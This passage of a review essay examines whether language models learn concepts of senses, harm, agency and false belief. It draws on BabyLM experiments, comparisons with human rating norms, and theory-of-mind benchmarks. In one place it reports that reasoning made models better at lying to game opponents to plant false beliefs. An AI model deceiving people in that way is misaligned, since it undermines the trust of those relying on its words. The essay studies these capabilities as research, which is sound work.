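A one-year-old has been awake for about 4,000 hours, longer than the whole video collection, yet recognises few of the 60 objects' names. Her knowledge then grows very fast in her second year. The models began learning after much less data but then improved more slowly. The comparison is rough, because each model went through its data many times in random order. Still, Frank and colleagues conclude that linking words to what is in view does not by itself produce the child's speed-up. They suggest that better memory, attention and skill at working out what other people mean may contribute.

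### Conversation and feedback

If being talked to matters, a model trained on conversation might learn things that a model trained on other text does not. Padovani, Bunzeck and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM*, trained a model on 10 million words of short exchanges between children and adults. The model picked a child's real reply over a random utterance 64% of the time, compared with 58% for a model trained on a standard mixture of text. But it scored 56% on the main BabyLM grammar test, compared with 72% for the standard model, and its world-knowledge score was 50%.

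The researchers then tried two kinds of further training. Training the model to prefer a real reply over a random one raised its score on replies from 64% to 68%. Reinforcement learning did not help. In one version, a larger language model rated how well the small model's replies fitted the conversation, and the score fell to 61%. Neither kind of training improved grammar or world knowledge much.

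This result rules out a simple recipe, but it provides little evidence about what children gain from being answered. The model's reward came either from comparing its reply with one that another model had written in the role of a child, or from a score for the reply. A child whose mother misunderstands her can see her mother fetch the wrong toy, and try again. The model never saw how a listener acted on its words, so it couldn't correct a misunderstanding in this way.

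### Data, design and innate knowledge

Success is more informative than failure in this kind of experiment. If a model with no built-in knowledge of a subject learns it from a set of data, the data contain enough information for at least one learner. A failure could come from the data, the model or the test. Researchers can narrow down the cause by changing one at a time, as Frank and colleagues did with the vision systems. The children's recordings contained enough information to teach the names of most of the 60 objects, but only to a learner that could already see well. Children might acquire that ability by looking around for months, or evolution might provide part of it.

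A model's success with a child's share of data does not show that children learn in the same way. The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that the speech a child hears fits infinitely many grammars, so children must be born with constraints that lead them to the right one. Language models have no obvious constraints of this kind, so a model that mastered grammar from a child's input would be evidence against his argument. Bazin and colleagues point out that models trained on realistic data generally do not reach human levels. Models also usually go through their text several times, up to ten in recent BabyLM contests, while a child hears each sentence once. The winners' use of other text illustrates that a model can train on as many words as a child hears but on different material.

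### Agents and harm

Very few of these studies have tested what the models understand about agents, and none appears to have tested what they understand about harm. In the closest study, *BabyReasoningBench*, Dhole (2026) gave multiple-choice versions of tasks from child psychology to two BabyLM models, one trained on 10 million words and the other on 100 million. Their scores on four sets of questions about false beliefs ranged from 36% to 91%. The model trained on more text scored higher on three of the sets. On the fourth, the Sally-Anne task, both models got 7 of 11 questions right.

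These scores are very uncertain because each set has only 11 questions. Someone guessing between two answers would get 7 or more right over a quarter of the time. The smaller model got 7 Sally-Anne questions right but only 4 in another set that also involved an object being moved while its owner was away. Either a shallow concept of belief or chance could produce that difference.

*Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) lists the official 2026 BabyLM tests, which include grammar, world knowledge and keeping track of objects in boxes. None is specifically about false beliefs or harm. Choshen and colleagues report that the competition's standard training collection turned out to contain more toxic and hateful text than the data behind some larger models, and that models trained on it could produce hate speech. The organisers released a cleaned version for 2026. To study harm, researchers could train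 identical models on the original and cleaned versions and compare what they learn about hurting people.

Researchers could also remove every "that hurts him" from the conversations with children in the training data and test what the model no longer predicts. But current models are probably too weak for this test. A model that can barely tell plausible everyday events from implausible ones would fail many questions about harm whether or not its training data included the fact that biting hurts.

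## How closely models' concepts match people's

Larger models learn far more than models trained on only as much text as a child encounters. Researchers can't control the larger models' training text, but they can compare the resulting concepts with people's. They usually ask people and models the same question about the same words, such as how strongly people experience a flower by smelling it, and check whether the answers follow the same pattern.

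Psychologists have large collections, called norms, of such ratings from people. The simplest comparison takes one feature at a time. If a model ranks thousands of words for smell in the same order as people, the correlation is 1, and if the rankings are unrelated, it is about 0. Representational similarity analysis combines several features. Pasta and roses both have a strong smell, but pasta is more like noodles once taste and appearance count too. Researchers calculate how far apart each pair of words is in people's ratings, do the same for the model's, and correlate the two sets of distances.

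### Badness, smell and movement

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared people and models on about 4,442 English words, using two sets of norms. For the Glasgow Norms, 829 people rated features that don't refer to a specific sense or movement, such as how good or bad a word's meaning is, how exciting it is and how easy it is to picture. For the Lancaster Norms, 3,500 people rated how much they experience what each word refers to through six senses, including interoception (sensations from inside the body, such as hunger), and through actions of five parts of the body.

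The researchers tested GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, which had learned from text alone, and GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, which had also learned from images. When they asked how strongly the model itself experienced a word, it kept replying that it had no body. They therefore asked how strongly people experience the word, so the models were predicting people's answers.

All four models did well at rating how good or bad a word is. Their correlations with people's average ratings were 0.93 for GPT-4, 0.90 for GPT-3.5, 0.87 for Gemini and 0.78 for PaLM. GPT-4 also did fairly well on touch (0.76) and hand and arm movements (0.66), but overall the models matched people much less closely on senses and movements.

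People disagree with each other too, so Xu and her co-authors also compared each model with individual people. They counted the features on which they found no sign that a model agreed with a person less than another person would:

| Kind of feature | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Gemini 1.0 Pro | PaLM 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No particular sense or movement (7 features) | 7 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Senses (6) | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
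| Movements (5) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the researchers combined the features, the similarity between models and people was highest for non-bodily features, lower for the senses and lowest for movements, but mainly in OpenAI's models. Even in those models, similarity was only very slightly lower for the senses than for non-bodily features, while the drop from the senses to movements was large. In Google's models, similarity was much lower for the senses than for non-bodily features, with no clear difference between the senses and movements.

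Training on images seemed to help. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 most for the features that go with vision in people's ratings, such as how easy a thing is to picture. How strongly a feature went with vision accounted for 70% of the variation in improvement between features, compared with 26% from PaLM to Gemini. But GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in much besides its training on images, and Gemini, which had learned from images and video, did not match individual people on any sense, including sight. Xu and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-V3, a later text-only model, did about as well as GPT-4.

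OpenAI and Google have long since replaced all four of the main models. A more recent comparison comes from Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, who had 21 models rate 751 nouns on 14 features. These are the correlations with people's ratings for some of them:

| Model | Senses | Self-motion | Emotion, morality and thought | Social |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
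| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3 8B (text only) | 0.81 | 0.38 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B (text and images) | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.76 |

The gap Xu's team found for the senses has largely disappeared in bigger models, at least on this set of nouns. Text-only Qwen3 8B did far better on the senses than its counterpart with visual training, so a model evidently doesn't need images to rate words this way. Larger models usually did much better on the senses than smaller ones in the same family. For example, the smallest Gemma 3 model scored −0.09 and the largest 0.70. Models are still weak on movement, and making them larger has not reliably helped.

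### When nobody asks about feelings

A rating question specifies which feature the model should consider. Chlapanis and his co-authors also repeated two studies in which people had to come up with the features themselves. In one, participants saw abstract nouns and listed whatever properties, situations or associations came to mind. For "justice", someone might think of a courtroom, or of her anger when a landlord kept her deposit. The researchers gave the models 293 such nouns with the original instructions and asked for four answers each. Another model then sorted the answers into four categories: senses and movement, emotion and internal states, social situations, and verbal associations.

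Compared with people, the models gave many more verbal associations and far fewer emotions and internal states. They mentioned senses and movement about as often as people did, but for different nouns. For each category, the researchers correlated how often models used it for each noun with how often people did. The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, averaged 0.37, while two groups of people would be expected to reach about 0.97. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 0.26. The models resembled each other much more than they resembled people, and larger models matched people no better than smaller ones.

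Some of this gap may exist because the people in that study had read German nouns, while the models got English translations. But the other study used different words and categories, and the best model again reached only about 0.36 on abstract words, against 0.91 for people. Models did better on concrete words, but none got past 0.53. A model had sorted the answers, but the results barely changed when people re-sorted three models' answers by hand.

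Chlapanis and colleagues blame training on next-word prediction, which rewards knowing which words go together. Post-training could be responsible instead, since the models they tested were assistants, which developers train to give informative answers. An assistant might treat the word "justice" as a request for something like a definition. Testing the same models before and after post-training would help separate the two explanations.

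The models seem to have more information about feelings than appears in their lists. Chlapanis and his colleagues examined two small Gemma 3 models using sparse autoencoders, which separate a model's internal activity into many features. For most of the rated qualities, they found a feature whose activity correlated at 0.6 to 0.8 with people's ratings. Some of these features matched people's ratings better than the model's own answers did, most clearly for the senses, where both models' answers were poor. Picking the best of many features inflates these correlations somewhat, but with 751 nouns, correlations that high are unlikely to be due to chance. When the researchers strengthened the feature for internal states, the model listed more of those states, so the feature has some influence on what the model writes.

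The models do well when a question names feelings but rarely bring them up unprompted. This is a little like the patients who had never felt pain and tended to underestimate it when a scene gave no cues. Still, listing associations for "justice" is very different from noticing an injury, and a model that never mentions anger in a word game might readily mention it to someone whose landlord has kept her deposit.

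### What word associations contain

A large model's ratings can be misleading because its training data may include the norms, the published human ratings used for comparison. To avoid this, Chen, Parti and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts*, used plain word vectors, which record only which other words a word tends to appear with and don't change from sentence to sentence. The vectors came from the text of Chinese web pages and news, without images.

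The researchers collected ratings of 3,000 Mandarin words on the same 11 senses and body parts as in the Lancaster Norms. They fitted a simple formula to predict the ratings from the words' vectors, using 90% of the words, then tested it on the rest. The average correlation between predicted and actual ratings was 0.62, with 0.78 for sight and 0.39 for taste. Distances between words across all 11 features correlated at 0.54. For "longing", people rated internal sensation 4.15 out of 5, and the formula predicted 3.61. The error was larger for "breakfast", which people rated 4.5 for taste and the formula predicted at 3.0.

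Gupta, Mintz and Thomason (2026), in *Words that make SENSE*, did something similar in English and then tried invented words, which have no associations. They asked 281 students which of several nonsense words best fitted a given sense or body part. The program's predictions matched the students' choices best for internal sensation (0.73) and hearing (0.69), and showed no clear relation to them for touch, smell or three of the body parts. The result for internal sensation may have little to do with bodies. Students were more likely to choose words containing "tion", an ending that English uses in many abstract nouns, including "emotion" and "frustration", and the program could have picked up the same cue from spelling.

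Even sentences about pain can often be identified from word associations alone. In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue and colleagues (2026) found a direction in the internal activity of 25 language models that distinguishes sentences about pain from sentences about fear, sadness and other things. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated the test with simple word vectors, averaging them across each sentence and ignoring word order. Given a pain sentence, such as "The knife slices into my finger", and one from the comparison set, this method scored the pain sentence higher 85% to 88% of the time. A researcher who finds pain in a model's internal activity may therefore have found only that words like "knife" and "slices" appear in similar contexts.

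Language models distinguish the speaker's pain from other people's, which averaged word associations mostly fail to do. On Tagliabue's scale, sentences about pain averaged 0.84 when the speaker was in pain and −0.07 when somebody else was, and the score dropped in all 25 models. With three of four sets of word vectors, other people's pain scored about as high as the speaker's, or higher. But the scale is a poor detector of harm, because the models' scores fall to about zero when someone else is hurt. The researchers built it from first-person sentences, so the models may well represent other people's pain in a way it doesn't pick up.

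*Interoceptive Divergence in Aesthetic Evaluation and Implications for Human-AI Alignment*, a 2026 paper, argues that internal bodily sensations are hard to learn from language even when millions of people have written about them. The results for "longing" are compatible with this. Word associations show that longing is something people feel inside, but not what it feels like or how it differs from hunger in ways that nobody has put into words. Xie and Alanwar's codebook proposal would predict this division, because it places the relations between concepts in text and the contents of those concepts elsewhere.

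### Comparing text with pictures and actions

Models' concepts can be compared with human perception as well as with people's ratings. In 2021, Abdou and colleagues found that the arrangement of colour words in language models was similar to the arrangement of the colours in human perception, although the models had learned only from text. This was surprising at the time, and it encouraged researchers to look for other perceptual structure in text.

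Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025) found in *Words That Make Language Models Perceive* that such structure can depend on what a model is asked to do. They gave text-only Qwen3 models captions of Wikipedia pictures and let them continue writing, with or without an instruction to imagine seeing the scene. A vision model trained only on images processed the pictures. The researchers then checked whether captions that were close together in the language model belonged to pictures that were close together in the vision model.

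One caption read "Nasi goreng Pattaya", the name of a fried-rice dish. Without an instruction to imagine seeing the dish, the language model wrote about where it is popular, and the caption's nearest neighbours included a species of lizard from Sri Lanka and a cultural centre in South Korea. With the instruction, the model described rice, omelette and sauce, and the nearest neighbours were other foods. Over about a thousand captions, the instruction to see brought the language model closer to the vision model, and an instruction to hear brought it closer to a model trained on sounds.

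The details had to suit the scene, since adding random visual words to the captions made the match worse. Removing sensory words from the model's text also made it worse. The practical benefit was small. The instruction raised a model's score from 64.8% to 67.1% when it answered yes-or-no questions about pictures from captions alone. Wang and colleagues take their results as a reply to Xu's, since weak sensory answers don't prove that a model lacks sensory information. The same could be true of feelings, and a model that rarely mentions them unprompted might do better if asked to imagine being the person concerned.

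Milano and Nolfi (2026), in *Alignment among Language, Vision and Action Representations*, compared language models with a simulated robot that learned to follow 108 instructions, such as "pick up the blue key", in a small grid of coloured balls, boxes and keys. The robot learned by imitating a program that could already follow the instructions. Its representations of the words started out blank and were shaped only by learning which actions to take. For each instruction, the researchers listed the 15 instructions with the most similar representations in the robot, and did the same for each language model. With Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek, the two lists shared about 70% of their instructions, compared with about 13% for random lists.

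Milano and Nolfi see this as evidence that language and action lead to a shared organisation of meaning, but their other figures suggest that the shared part is coarse. The robot and the language models agreed on the most similar instruction only about 5% of the time. The 108 instructions combine six verb phrases, three objects and six colours, so each verb phrase appears in 18 of them. Two systems that grouped instructions by verb phrase and otherwise ordered them at random would share 88% of their 15 closest matches and agree on the closest one 6% of the time, close to what the researchers found. Distinguishing "pick up" from "avoid" is useful, but a child learns much more than that by picking things up.

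Visual training added little to models' knowledge of how things look and feel in *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The study compared four text models with versions of them that had visual training, using 1,400 multiple-choice questions written for the test, such as which fruit has the roughest skin, or whether your elbows are higher or lower than your hips when you stand with your hands behind your back. The visual versions scored only 2.3 percentage points higher on average. If contact with the world added much to a model's concepts, the difference should have been larger.

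The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, got 69% right, compared with 86% for a group of graduate students. Its mistakes were mostly about vision. On sound, touch, taste and smell it got 92%, slightly more than the students' 88%. Many of the visual questions required mentally turning or folding a shape, so they tested spatial reasoning as much as knowledge of how things look. Newer models have replaced all the ones tested and may well do better on the visual questions. The finding most likely to still hold is that a model can answer questions about touch and taste as well as people can without having touched or tasted anything.

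### Why a matching rating proves little

Training can improve a model's ratings without giving it anything resembling experience. In *How does fine-tuning improve sensorimotor representations in large language models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, whose ratings of senses and movements were poor. Its distances between words initially correlated with people's at only 0.19. Training on people's ratings raised this to 0.72, and training on Dutch ratings raised it to 0.58 for English words. The higher score doesn't show whether the model already had the relevant knowledge and learned to express it on the scale, or learned a new pattern from the ratings.

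The training also transferred poorly between tasks. When Wu and her co-authors taught the model about the senses through questions and answers instead, its ratings hardly improved. This suggests that good ratings may not reliably predict how a model will answer questions, let alone what it will do.

A correlation over thousands of words can also be high even if the model is badly wrong about a few important ones. And two systems can arrange their concepts in the same way without the concepts being about the same things, as the argument based on Newman's work showed.

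An inference is harder to get right by association alone than a rating is, because it commits the model to a claim about a particular case. Suppose a model rates "scald" as very bad, very painful and closely connected with the skin. It could have learned all of that from the words that usually surround "scald". The same model then reads a plumber's note that a nursery's bath taps run at 60 °C. The note doesn't mention injury, so to see the problem the model has to connect the temperature with what water that hot does to a toddler's skin. If the model also manages the nursery's maintenance list, the most informative evidence is whether it moves the taps to the top.

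Poor ratings are weak evidence too. People rarely need to say how much they experience "justice" with their torso, and a model could do badly at that but still accurately describe what injustice does to people.

### Which parts of harm and agency text recovers well

Models' answers and internal representations both closely match people's judgments of how bad things are, which is probably the most important part of "harm". According to *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025), the positions of words on 28 scales inside language models correlate highly with people's ratings, and good versus bad is one of the main dimensions in such ratings. Models also do well on morality, emotion and social life, which matter for recognising betrayal, humiliation or fraud.

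The results for internal sensation are mixed. In Xu's study, GPT-4 agreed with individual people about it almost as well as they agreed with each other, while GPT-3.5 and both of Google's models agreed with them much less. Most of the evidence concerns whether a word involves a feeling inside the body. The ratings don't cover how bad the feeling is, how long it lasts or what makes it worse, which someone deciding whether to delay a patient's morphine needs to know. They also don't show whether a model would take the patient's pain into account before anyone mentioned it.

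Models also match people better on some parts of the concept of an agent than on others. Their ratings of thought and social relations, which are central to being an agent, are close to people's. They do worst on movement, and the only movement feature in the 2026 ratings was self-motion. Some raters may have understood this as moving under one's own power and others as moving one's own body. In either sense, children learn about self-motion early, and infants seem to treat it as a sign of a goal.

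Writers usually state who acted, as in "the man pushed the trolley". If a model instead read a warehouse log that listed only the positions of a trolley, a forklift and a worker every second, it would have to work out from the movements alone which of them was steering towards which.

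## Tests of what models understand about agents and intentions

Models rate words for thought and social life much as people do, but these ratings don't show whether a model can tell what a particular person believes or is trying to do. Researchers usually test this with short stories, most of which are false-belief tasks like the one about Sally and Anne. A model will fail these tasks if it tracks only the facts of the story and not what each character believes.

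### The transparent bag

In 2023 Michal Kosinski reported that language models did about as well as children on false-belief tasks. Ullman responded the same year with small alterations such as the transparent bag of popcorn. The two forms of that story compare as follows:

| | Standard story | Ullman's alteration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The bag | Full of popcorn, labelled "chocolate", opaque | Full of popcorn, labelled "chocolate", transparent |
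| What the character can see | The label | The label and the popcorn |
| What she believes is inside | Chocolate | Popcorn |
| GPT-3.5's answer | Chocolate | Chocolate, with a probability of 95% |

Kosinski's fuller 2024 study used forty new tasks so that models could not have memorised them. A research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote the tasks. GPT-4 solved 75% of them, which Keller and Eisenmann describe as about the level of a six-year-old. Memorised wording could not explain that result, but the study didn't settle why models had so much trouble with the transparent bag.

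Ullman thought that models were relying on a story's resemblance to others in their training text. In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (2024), Pi and colleagues changed the transparent-bag story a little at a time and concluded that many of the errors came from poor knowledge of bags and sight. If they are right, the models could often infer what a character believes from what she sees, but failed to work out what she sees.

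### Newer models and altered stories

Ullman's stories are now public and may be in newer models' training data, so de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, wrote new ones on the same principles. They mostly tested reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. All the models date from 2025. Each story came with two questions, and models earned points for a correct answer and a sound explanation. These are the shares of the available points:

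| Altered story | GPT-5 | Claude with reasoning | Claude without reasoning | DeepSeek-R1 | Grok 3 mini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A see-through shoe box has a misleading label | 100% | 100% | 50% | 100% | 75% |
| A driver who can't read passes a road sign | 50% | 100% | 75% | 75% | 100% |
| A friend has already told the character what is in the box | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% | 100% |
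| The character wrote the misleading label himself | 75% | 100% | 50% | 100% | 75% |
| The absent character hears by phone that a flower will move | 100% | 100% | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| The flower moves from a transparent bag to an aquarium | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The flower moves from the top of a chest to the top of a suitcase | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In the last two stories, Adu leaves a flower in plain view and goes to school, and Lin moves it to another visible spot. When Adu comes back, he should see at once where it is. The models usually answered that he would look in the old place. In its reasoning about the suitcase, Claude called the story a "classic false belief task" and gave the answer that fits the classic version. A shallow concept of belief would produce this mistake.

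De Haan and colleagues think the flower stories are hard because a reader has to picture the room. The wording of the stories supports a related explanation, that models have trouble inferring what a character can see. The shoe-box story states that you can see what is inside, while the flower stories leave the reader to infer what Adu can see. Models did well on the shoe-box story and badly on the flower stories, much as Pi's team would expect. But the researchers did not retest the flower stories with the missing fact added, or test people for comparison. Both stories also state that Adu doesn't know what happened while he was away, which might mislead some people too.

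### What Mary will do

Someone who understands belief should be able to predict how a person's beliefs will affect what they do. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tests this with 1,147 two-sentence stories that avoid words like "see" and "believe". In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy crisps, and Mary picks it up in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model has to decide whether Mary is aware of the mould, whether she will pay for the crisps or report them, and, if she pays, whether that was reasonable. Guessing would score 50% on each question. The researchers later tested newer models such as GPT-5.

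| Model | Is Mary aware? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

A score of 15% is much worse than guessing, so GPT-4o usually chose the answer that would be right if Mary knew about the mould. In another story, Emily's neighbour sees her carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. GPT-4o predicted that the neighbour would keep away and call animal control. When told to think step by step, it wrote that the neighbour would put safety first "upon knowing or suspecting" there was a snake, and gave the same wrong answer.

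The question about reasonableness can be read another way, since buying mouldy crisps is a bad idea whatever Mary knows. Gu's team tried several other wordings on three models, but no score exceeded 30%. The question about what Mary will do doesn't have this ambiguity. Three people had to agree on the likely action before a story entered the test. People also answered the three kinds of question more consistently than the models did.

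One possible cause is the way people write stories. A writer who mentions mouldy crisps at the start usually intends a character to find them, so a model trained to continue stories may learn to predict that a character will. People read such stories too, but they have also bought hundreds of sealed packets without thinking about mould. Gu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

A reminder helped. When the prompt included the model's own answer about Mary's awareness, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 67% to 97% for predicting what she would do and from 25% to 84% for judging whether that was reasonable. GPT-4o reached 83% on prediction but only 42% on judgment. A general instruction to consider everybody's mental state made little difference. The models could use information about Mary's awareness when reminded of it, but often did not use it otherwise.

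*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) reports the same gap in three small open models. Llama 3.1 8B correctly identified what characters knew 99.4% of the time but predicted their actions correctly only 28.9% of the time. A reminder raised the action score to 63.2%. Giving the model similar questions with their answers raised the action score to 66%, but lowered its score for judging whether actions were reasonable from 26% to 14%. Both scores should have risen if the model had needed only prompting to use its concept of belief.

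Llama 3.1 8B scored 55% on the questions about reasonableness in Gu's study but 26% in Saxena's, presumably because the two teams presented or scored the questions differently.

### Making somebody believe something

Predicting an action only requires a model to answer a question. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) instead gave models a list of beliefs to produce in other characters without persuading them verbally. One simple goal is for Olivia to believe that a laptop is in the desk drawer when it is in the filing cabinet. The model can put the laptop in the drawer while Olivia watches, send her to another room, and then move the laptop to the cabinet.

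The researchers used 600 such tasks, set in places such as a hospital and a hotel. Of these, 440 required at least one false belief, and many combined two or three goals or involved what one character thinks another believes. Each task also had a question version, in which the model read a story that achieved the same goals and then answered questions about it. A model passed only if it met every goal or answered every question correctly. These are the results for the false-belief tasks:

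| | Passed by acting | Passed by answering questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 79.5% | 76.8% |
| People | about 55% | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.5% | 80.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36.4% | 80.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33.6% | 84.1% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.2% | 10.0% |

The four best models did about equally well on the questions, but GPT-5 was far better at carrying out the tasks. It completed 74 of the 102 tasks whose questions it had failed, so a model that answers a question wrongly may still be able to use the concept. Slater and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 may cope better with tasks in this format because developers increasingly train models to act as agents.

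The human score comes from 40 online workers, who moved people and objects around a screen with a mouse. They had all passed two practice tasks, but they were not experts and had little stake in the outcome. Their success varied less between settings than GPT-5's, which suggests the model relied more on details that should not matter.

The task also removes much of what makes people hard to predict, because characters go wherever the player sends them and never question the reason. The instructions to participants also stated who could see what, including that containers are opaque. GPT-5's success shows that it can plan around beliefs when given explicit rules about who can see what, which the flower stories leave out.

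### What the player does not know

*Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) tested 28 models, including some from 2026, with a new game. A search of four open training collections, totaling about 4.6 trillion tokens, found hardly any text that resembled the game's distinctive wording.

The model plays with a teammate against two opponents. It reads who puts which object in which container, and who leaves the room. It then learns which character will have to name the contents of one container to earn a point. The model can first ask somebody what is in a container or tell somebody, losing half a point either way, or it can pass without losing anything. A good player tells the teammate only when he is wrong or uninformed, and asks only when its own information may be out of date.

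When models had to act without writing out any reasoning, those older than GPT-5 did no better than chance. More recent ones matched people at judging what others knew, but none did much better than chance at recognising its own ignorance. In one round, an opponent put an apple in the box, then the model's character left while the others stayed. Someone could have swapped the apple after that, so the model should have asked its teammate, but GPT-5 passed instead of asking.

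Ackerman then varied the task to find out where the better models went wrong. He asked six of them directly what the characters knew or believed, and gave seven of them a list of everyone's knowledge in place of the story:

| | Acting on the story | Answering a direct question | Acting on a list of who knows what |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model's own knowledge | 53% | 62% | 92% |
| The teammate's knowledge | 89% | 95% | 98% |
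| Whether the teammate's belief is true or false | 64% | 99.7% (asked what he believes) | 97% |

The models could nearly always identify the teammate's false belief, but they often lost half a point by telling him something he already knew. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 told its teammate that there was an orange in the bag, even though he had seen someone put it there. This resembles the result in *SimpleToM*, where models could also identify what a character believed but failed to use that information.

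The models' trouble with their own knowledge was different, because they also did badly when asked about it directly. In an ordinary story, readers can assume that nothing important changed unless the narrator mentions it. The text of this game records only what the player saw, but models may have read it as a complete account. Children have often come back to a room to find that somebody has moved their toys, while a text-trained model has only read about such things. That experience can't be enough by itself, though, since children acquire a similar ability only after the age of five, as Ackerman notes.

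Most of the difficulty disappeared when models reasoned in writing. The best models then scored almost perfectly on every part of the game, and GPT-5 worked out that the others could have moved the apple, so it asked its teammate. Reasoning also made models better at lying to opponents when lying helped them. However, the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lied less than earlier ones, so being able to plant a false belief does not imply being inclined to do it.

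Ackerman's human comparison is only a check that the game makes sense. He recruited ten people through online AI alignment groups, and they did well on every part.

Extra events in the story made little difference to the models that acted without reasoning, but extra changes in what characters knew or believed made them perform worse. That suggests these models were tracking beliefs but had limited capacity to do so. Nguyen, Phan and Gonzalez (2026), in *Dynamic Theory of Mind as a Temporal Memory Problem*, found a related limit in conversations where someone's beliefs change. In one, a customer assumes he can book a table for the same day, then learns that the restaurant needs 24 hours' notice. Models were good at identifying what the person believed after the change but much worse at recalling what he believed before. The six models were small or dated, so newer ones may not have this problem.

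### What somebody is trying to do

Researchers have tested models' understanding of intentions less thoroughly than their understanding of beliefs, but De Haan's team also gave their models the Strange Stories, a psychological test in which a reader has to explain why a character said something untrue. The models made no mistakes on lies, pretence, jokes, white lies or misunderstandings, and few on sarcasm and double bluffs. In one story, a packet of flour bursts all over a kitchen, and the father walks in and remarks on how clean everything is. As with the flower, two models went wrong here. They considered sarcasm but decided that he had not noticed the mess, even though it would be obvious to anyone in the room.

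The Strange Stories are well known, so models may have learned the answers from text. Games against an opponent that adapts are harder to memorise. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026), Sohail, Zhong and colleagues had people and models play an employee who decides in each of 150 rounds whether to work or shirk. A computer program played the employer, deciding when to inspect and adapting to what the employee seemed to expect. GPT-5 earned about as much as the 67 human players. GPT-4.1 earned much less, but caught up when the researchers told it to predict the employer's choice before making its own.

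Good earnings are weaker evidence of understanding than they appear. The same instruction raised the earnings of DeepSeek's model and Gemini 2.0 Flash, although DeepSeek's predictions were no better than chance and Gemini's were worse. Something other than accurate prediction must have helped them. Groups that switched between working and shirking more often also tended to earn more, so the instruction may have helped partly by making the models vary their choices. GPT-5's results in rock-paper-scissors are more convincing because it adjusted to programs of three levels of sophistication and did better than people.

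### Looking for beliefs inside a model

A model could get these answers right by representing what a character believes or by using a collection of cues, so researchers also look at what happens inside it. One method is to train a probe, a simple program that predicts a character's belief from the model's internal activity. Ackerman cites a 2024 study by Wentao Zhu and colleagues as evidence that probes can do this. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but the model may not use it. The probe may also reflect word associations, as could the pain direction that Tagliabue and colleagues found. Altering the internal activity, as researchers did with the board-game models, is a stronger test.

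In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) adapted a method from brain imaging to find the parts of a model that matter for theory of mind. They compared the model's activity on stories that require reasoning about minds, including false-belief stories, with its activity on control stories that don't. The units whose activity differs most are candidates for supporting theory of mind. An earlier study with far fewer stories found no strong evidence that such units matter, but Tsvilodub's team reports causal evidence that they do.

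The team mainly asked whether the same machinery also supports pragmatics, the ability to work out what a speaker means beyond the literal words. Someone who says "It's cold in here" may want you to close the window, and understanding that requires guessing what the speaker wants. In people, the two abilities use overlapping brain regions.

Across 48 open models, scores on theory of mind and pragmatics correlated at 0.68. A model's theory-of-mind score also predicted its pragmatics score better than its scores on general language tests did. Tsvilodub and colleagues consider these results, together with the experiments on internal units, suggestive evidence that models use shared machinery for both abilities. The correlation alone is weak support, because models that are good at one kind of reasoning tend to be good at others. If the sharing is real, it counts against the idea that models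 have learned separate tricks for each test. The largest model had 72 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for the leading commercial models.

### Old failures and remaining ones

Many of the failures that started the debate have disappeared, at least in the best models. Reasoning models rarely fail when a false-belief story is reworded, or when it involves a see-through box and spells out that people can see inside. They can also handle an unfamiliar game. Models such as Claude 3 Haiku could not act on other people's beliefs, but GPT-5 can do so better than ordinary participants when the rules are clear. A purely shallow concept of belief would not explain these results.

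The remaining failures mostly occur when nothing in the text indicates that someone's knowledge matters. The model has to infer without being prompted that Adu can see the flower, that Mary can't see the mould or that its own information may be out of date. Missing knowledge about sight explains the failure with the flower better than the failure with Mary, because models correctly identify that she is unaware of the mould. Reasoning helps a lot in Ackerman's game but much less with Mary, where GPT-5 scored only 64% on predicting what she would do. Newer models have replaced GPT-5 and may do better.

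In a clinic, this weakness could do harm even if the model has a sound concept of belief. Suppose an AI assistant moves a patient's dialysis to an earlier day and has no instruction to notify her. If asked whether she knows about the change, it will almost certainly answer that she doesn't. But unless it also predicts that she will therefore turn up on the old day, it may not call her.

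## Tests of what models understand about harm

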